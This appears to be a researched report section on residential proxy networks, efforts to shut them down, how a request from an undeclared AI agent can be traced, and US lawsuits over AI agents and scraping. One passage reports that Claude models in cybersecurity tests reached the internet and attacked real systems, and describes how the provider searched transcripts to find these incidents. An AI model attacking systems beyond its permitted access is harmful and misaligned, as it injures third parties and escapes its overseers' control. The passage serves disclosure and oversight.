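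The damage to Alarum lasted longer than the damage to IPIDEA apparently did. Alarum's shares lost about 67% of their value in a week. Karatas (2026) reports in *NetNut Takedown* that the network was still disrupted on 13 July, when Alarum announced cuts affecting about a third of its staff. Alarum disputes the researchers' findings about the Popa botnet. As of late October, the authorities had announced no criminal charges.

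When the seizure took NetNut down, customers of the brands that resold it also lost capacity, even if they had never heard of NetNut. Operators that hide behind a proxy network therefore risk outages on top of the fees they pay. An operator that depends on up-to-date prices may have to keep a second supplier, and can't easily tell whether the second is reselling the first. Karatas notes that resellers which moved from IPIDEA to NetNut can move again.

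Authorities have also acted against smaller networks. In March, US investigators led an international operation against SocksEscort, which had infected thousands of home and office routers, and obtained warrants for a few dozen domains, according to the IRS's *Authorities dismantle global malicious proxy service that deployed malware* (2026).

None of these accounts compares prices before and after. The two prices quoted at the start of this section, a few dollars a gigabyte in July and $4 in October, both date from after the action against IPIDEA, and the second dates from three months after the seizure of NetNut. They come from different sellers, so they can't show a trend, but at least one large company was still selling at a price where fetching a light page through a proxy costs almost nothing. Customers on unlimited plans may have faced the bigger increase. Someone who used 2,000 GB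 a month on a fixed-fee plan from an IPIDEA brand would pay $8,000 a month for the same amount at $4 a gigabyte.

### Taking the proxy out of the television

Television makers can cut off proxy networks' supply of home connections without going to court. Sutter (2026), in *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies*, found proxy kits in 2,058 of the 6,038 LG and Samsung apps that the security firm Spur scanned. A month later, LG told KrebsOnSecurity that a residential proxy network "is not an intended use for LG smart TVs". LG asked developers to remove the proxy option and said it would suspend any app that kept it. Samsung followed in August. Keverenge (2026), in *Samsung follows LG in killing Smart TV apps*, reports that Samsung had already blocked new apps containing the kits and was working to remove the old ones.

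Bright Data's kit accounted for most of those that Spur found. The company replied that it complies with LG's and Samsung's terms. It does have a consent screen, whatever its merits, so the ban is a slightly awkward remedy. LG and Samsung can remove apps from their own stores, which mostly reduces the supply of connections to a company that asks permission. They have no control over the off-brand boxes whose owners nobody asked. If the ban makes connections from consenting homes scarcer, a buyer who cares only about price has one more reason to use connections from homes that never consented.

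On 2 November, Google acted against XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). By Google's account, the boxes' Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had infected them on purpose. The malware loaded when the owner first switched on the box, and Videostrong then sold access to others, who installed their own software. Google took down the control domains, cut ties with Videostrong and closed the gap that had let the malware past its tests. It expects the action to cut the botnet's partners off from at least 10 million more devices, a figure that is a forecast, like the nine million for IPIDEA.

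The infected boxes regularly downloaded kits from several proxy companies, including NetNut and Honeygain, which belongs to Oxylabs. Oxylabs promises on its sales page that its pool contains only "consenting, informed users", and it did not answer Krebs on Security's request for comment. Finding the kit on the boxes doesn't show that Oxylabs knew how it got there, but people who bought an already infected box hadn't agreed to anything.

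Investors don't seem to expect the trade to end soon. In October, three months after the NetNut seizure, Oxylabs relaunched as Source with $130 million from the private equity firm Warburg Pincus. The deal reportedly valued the business at $3.6 billion.

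## Who is answerable for an undeclared agent?

The expected penalty for hiding depends on whether anyone can trace the request and whether the law then holds somebody responsible for it. Suppose an agent behind a residential proxy logs in to the hotel site with a stolen password and books ten rooms on the victim's saved card. The request comes from the television in Manchester at 19:42, and the family who own it know nothing about the booking.

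### Following one log line backwards

The hotel can look up which internet provider the address belongs to, because that information is public. To find out more, the hotel depends on other people's records.

| Who | What they may have | Who can get it | Why the trail may end there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel site | Address, time, account and pages opened | The hotel has it already | The log lacks a port number |
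| Internet provider | The customer who had the address at 19:42 | Police with a legal demand, or the hotel with a court order | The record is gone, or many customers shared the address |
| Household | A television with proxy software on it | Police with a warrant, or anyone the family lets look | The television never knew who sent the traffic |
| Proxy company | The account that used this exit node at 19:42 | Courts and police with power over the company | No logs, a false name, or a reseller |
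| Agent's operator | The session and the user who started it | Courts and police with power over the operator | The operator kept nothing, or is the culprit |
| User | The instruction, and the device that gave it | Police with a warrant, or the hotel by suing | Somebody else was using the account |

The internet provider can't identify the customer from an address and a time alone if it puts hundreds of customers behind one CGNAT address. It tells their connections apart by port number, so the hotel would have to supply that number too. RFC 6302, an IETF recommendation from 2011, advises sites to record visitors' port numbers for this reason. The hotel's log format, like other common ones, leaves them out.

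Providers don't give out customers' names on request. In England, the hotel could ask a court for a Norwich Pharmacal order, which makes a party innocently involved in wrongdoing disclose who was responsible. In the United States, a company typically sues an unnamed "John Doe" and then subpoenas the provider for the customer's name. Either process takes time, and the provider may delete its records before it is finished. British law lets the government order providers to keep connection records for up to a year, while the United States has no general federal rule requiring providers to keep them.

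An examiner might learn from the television's software which network to ask, but a different company may have sold the service. *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes "wranglers" that push traffic to home devices, and lists their business relationships with proxy sellers as something that still needs mapping.

Suppose the hotel has to trace the user through four companies: the internet provider, the wrangler, the proxy seller and the agent's operator. If each has a 70% chance (an invented figure) of still holding a usable record and handing it over, the hotel succeeds only 24% of the time.

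An investigator can sometimes skip the internet provider and the household. IPinfo and similar companies record which proxy networks an address belonged to, so the hotel could go straight to the proxy company with the address and the time. But many addresses are in more than one network, so the hotel might have to ask several companies, most of which would have nothing to tell it.

### When the household gets the blame

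The internet provider's record lists the person who pays the bill, so the first person an investigator identifies had no part in the request.

The closest well-documented case involves an unsecured Wi-Fi network rather than a residential proxy. In 2011, the Associated Press reported that federal agents had raided a home in Buffalo, New York, and accused the owner of downloading child abuse images. They cleared him within days and later arrested a neighbour who had been using his Wi-Fi.

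The Buffalo agents could look for their suspect next door, but a proxy customer may be on another continent, and the household may have little evidence that he exists. The Institute for Security and Technology writes that malware has infected very few of the devices in these networks, and that most run seemingly normal software. A virus scan of the Manchester television might therefore find nothing, which would make an innocent family look guilty. The family's best evidence is the television with its software still on it, and they could easily destroy that evidence by resetting the television.

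### The AI provider's records

An agent that uses a commercial AI model leaves another set of records. At each step, its software sends the model an instruction and either the page's text or a screenshot, and the model returns the next action. The company that runs the model may therefore have a record of the page, the instruction, the time and the customer's account, even if the agent reaches the hotel site through a residential proxy.

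Anthropic used records like these to find break-ins by its own models. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models that had been told they had no internet access were in fact connected to it, and they attacked real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on 30 July. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic explained how it had searched:

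1. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents.
2. In August, while gathering transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, it noticed a set that the scan had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January.
3. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%.
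4. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic worked out whom its models had attacked by reading transcripts of its own tests, so the search didn't depend on victims noticing anything or keeping logs. It notified everyone affected. Even under these ideal conditions, one break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

A hotel that wanted an AI provider's records searched would have to give the provider something to look for. The television's address would be useless because it normally isn't in the model's input. A booking reference would be much better because it appears on a page the agent read. A site could also print a different invented detail on every visit, as Seiden and colleagues did in their experiment with chatbots.

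The provider would still have to agree to search, or a court would have to order it to. Under some business contracts, the provider doesn't keep the customer's prompts. Providers sometimes act without being asked. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had thwarted what it called the first large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025, in Fortune). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company says it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. Anthropic evidently can connect activity to accounts, but it also chose which cases to publish.

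The account may be under a false name. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so that they could train their own models on its answers. It said that commercial proxy services had resold access to Claude through large networks of such accounts, mixing the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. These services needn't route traffic through people's home devices, as residential proxies do, but they cause the same problem for an investigator, who finds the reseller instead of the customer.

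AI providers' records don't help when an operator runs its own copy of an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, because the model's developer has no record of what the agent did. If the operator rents the computers, the hosting company may know who paid for them, but it probably has no transcript.

A transcript is also better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. A court deciding whether somebody intended an intrusion will learn more from the user's instruction than from the model's written reasoning.

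### Who "accessed" Amazon?

Even when an agent's operator and user are both known, the question remains which of them has to answer for it. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is about this question. Amazon knew the agent was Perplexity's, so nobody needed to trace it.

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in the User-Agent, and restrict them to the public parts of the site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a customer's account. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), writes that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use the store, and that Perplexity declined to send a User-Agent that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. In an October 2025 letter,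 Amazon (2025) insisted that agents which buy things for customers must "operate transparently", and it sued Perplexity in November.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and on a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtained information. It must also show that it lost at least $5,000 within a year. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon would probably succeed and barred Comet's agent from customers' accounts. On 4 August, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, overturned that order.

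The appeals court decided the matter on the word "access". The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the court held that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", in a passage quoted by McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The person who used the tool was the customer. The court reached this conclusion from the way Comet's traffic flows, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes:

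1. The customer's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions, and the Assistant carries them out in the customer's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at a checkout, and Amazon replied that the Assistant does far more. According to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested a different analogy at the hearing, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then goes in. The court didn't choose between the analogies and held only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions isn't, by itself, entering Amazon's computers.

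This reasoning favours operators of local agents, even though those agents are harder for a site to recognise. A cloud agent's operator can't rely on it, because its own servers contact the site. Ropes & Gray accordingly advises AI companies that designs in which the user's device contacts the site carry less risk.

An operator that adds a relay may weaken its legal position. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's article, recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG. As he understands the murky facts, ticket brokers ran RMG's software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through many addresses to avoid blocks. Goldman thinks a software company that helps its users enough could cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the one who acted.

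The ruling doesn't say whether an agent must identify itself. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court never reached the questions of whether Perplexity had authorisation or how much Amazon had lost. It also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users. Everything-PR reports that the full court refused to rehear the case on 10 September and that the case went back to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amazon's amended complaint, reported on 21 September, which relies on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data from its own servers contradicted. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's Muse, complaining among other things that the agent didn't identify itself while browsing.

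Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, hadn't accessed them "without authorization". But a lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, however. Amazon's customers agreed to its terms, so if they are the ones who accessed the site, they may also be the ones who broke those terms. Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon could sue them. A site has to find a scraper before it can enforce any terms, and a scraper that never opened an account is harder to hold to them.

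### Should an agent get its user's access?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which joined Mozilla and other groups in filing a brief on Perplexity's side, thinks the appeals court was right on the law and the technology because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The woman in Leeds is already allowed to log in, compare rooms and pay. On this view, she needs no further permission to have software click for her, just as she needs none to use a password manager. The court worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary AI browser users criminals, and said that barring the agent "would impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports.

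Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The Software & Information Industry Association backed Amazon's request for a rehearing and complained that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an operator answers for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

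The argument for the user's access is good, but it mainly supports letting her use an agent. It doesn't by itself explain why the agent should pass for an ordinary browser. The reason is that Amazon would block an agent that identified itself, so a right to use one would be worth little if the agent had to do so. A law that required agents to identify themselves would therefore also have to specify when a site may turn them away, because otherwise the site alone would decide whether they get access.

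### Is a proxy a way of breaking a lock?

Google and Reddit have tried copyright law instead. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately forbids supplying tools for doing so. In December 2025, a New York judge ruled in litigation against OpenAI that ignoring robots.txt doesn't count as circumvention (Sookman, 2025). The measure in the Google and Reddit cases is SearchGuard, which protects Google's results with captchas and other tests that a visitor's browser must pass.

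SerpApi, a company with about 42 staff, sends automated searches to Google disguised as ordinary users and sells the results. Google sued it in December 2025. On 20 July 2026, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed the claim over ordinary results. Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO's and Webmasters, Googles' SERPAPI "Scraping" Lawsuit Tossed* quotes her reasoning that where results contain no copyrighted content, Google's SearchGuard "cannot be said to effectively control access". Google could try again over copyrighted material such as licensed images, but it had to allege that the owners had authorised SearchGuard to protect that material. Google filed a new complaint, and SerpApi (2026) argued in reply that it still didn't allege this. On 9 November the judge dismissed what remained, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi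 a Second Time* (2026). Dobler (2026), in *Google scheitert erneut mit der DMCA-Klage gegen SerpApi*, gives 30 November as Google's deadline for another attempt.

Reddit's case has gone better, and it bears more directly on proxies. In October 2025, Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two proxy companies, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025) summarises the complaint, which alleges that SerpApi and the proxy companies took Reddit's content from Google's results to resell it, and that Perplexity bought from at least one of them. According to the complaint, Reddit also created a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and Perplexity's answers reproduced its contents within hours. Reddit could connect the post to Perplexity without tracing an IP address, although the test doesn't show who did the scraping.

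Perplexity replied that this part of the law doesn't cover indirect involvement, and that Reddit couldn't sue it for merely buying scraped data. It called the steps between it and the alleged wrongdoing a "daisy chain" (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims*, 2026). SerpApi's founder stressed in a company statement that Reddit's users had posted their contributions publicly and freely (SerpApi, 2026).

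On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let the main circumvention claims against SerpApi and Perplexity go ahead. Reddit alleged that SerpApi's tool got past SearchGuard using methods including proxies and fake User-Agent strings, and the judge found that this plausibly described circumvention, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026). He also held that the law covers those who use such a tool as well as those who make it, and that Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity was a user because it set the parameters and "conduct[ed] the actual queries itself". He dismissed another claim about supplying tools, along with Reddit's state-law claims.

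If Reddit proves its case, an AI company won't necessarily escape responsibility by hiring a contractor to hide for it. But a company that only buys a finished collection of pages would be further from the conduct the judge described, so a win for Reddit would only partly stop companies from using contractors to avoid responsibility.

The two judges reached different results less than two weeks apart, partly because the plaintiffs' evidence of permission differed. According to Shopifreaks' *Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026), Engelmayer noted that Reddit's licence with Google names specific prohibited uses, whereas Google had only said that it held licences in general. Neither judge has decided whether the allegations are true. The July ruling didn't cover the two proxy companies, which Reddit's *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026)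 still listed as defendants in April. A plaintiff whose claims survive this far can normally demand the other side's documents, so the case may reveal customer records that websites could not get by asking.

### What could the law require?

Proxy companies would be easier to investigate if the law made them check who their customers are and record which account used which exit node. The law could also require them to get real consent from households. The Institute for Security and Technology discussed the subject with internet providers, threat researchers and law enforcement in February 2026. In its account of the meeting, it suggested that policymakers look at app stores and retailers, which could keep proxy software out of homes, and ask what powers authorities already have to disrupt criminal networks. It did not propose that proxy companies be required to check customers, keep records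 or get consent.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of them. Its definition of cloud services was broad enough to include proxy services. But the proposal was about hacking and the training of AI models from abroad, and wouldn't have covered American customers.

A record-keeping duty wouldn't cost much. An entry with the time, the exit node and the customer's account might take 100 bytes, so a company that relayed ten million connections a day would store about a gigabyte daily. The serious objection is privacy. If each entry included the destination, the company would have a history of every site visited by its customers, who may include journalists and researchers studying censorship, and a government or a thief could take it.

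The company could leave the destination out of each log entry. The hotel already knows that somebody visited it from the Manchester television at 19:42, so the entry needs to show only whose account was using the television then. If several customers were using it at once, port numbers could distinguish them. This would be much less intrusive, although a hostile government that runs a website could still use the entry to identify a visitor. Resellers would need the same duty to keep records, because otherwise the network owner's records would identify only the reseller. The duty would do little about a botnet whose owners already ignore the law.

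Laws that require bots to identify themselves mostly protect people from mistaking a machine for a person. California's law, in force since 2019, bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. An agent that requests a page from a hotel's server isn't talking to anybody, so neither rule clearly covers it. The US BOTS Act of 2016 instead forbids getting around the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits, whether or not the software identifies itself.

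A general duty to identify agents would hurt some people who have good reasons for anonymity. It would end Consumer Reports' anonymous price checks, and a reporter investigating a company might have to announce every automated visit to it. If breaking the duty counted as hacking, both could face prosecution. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. Goldman also worries about contracts, under which people could incur serious liability just by failing to check the terms of every site they visit. He accepts that site owners need some legal power to keep out hostile traffic, but expects them to claim too much.

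A narrower law could require an agent to identify itself only when it logs in, buys something or changes an account. Users have usually given the site a name by then, so they would lose little privacy. Such a law would have covered the Assistant's purchases on Amazon and the ten hotel rooms, though a thief would presumably ignore it. It would not cover anonymous reading, which includes most scraping.
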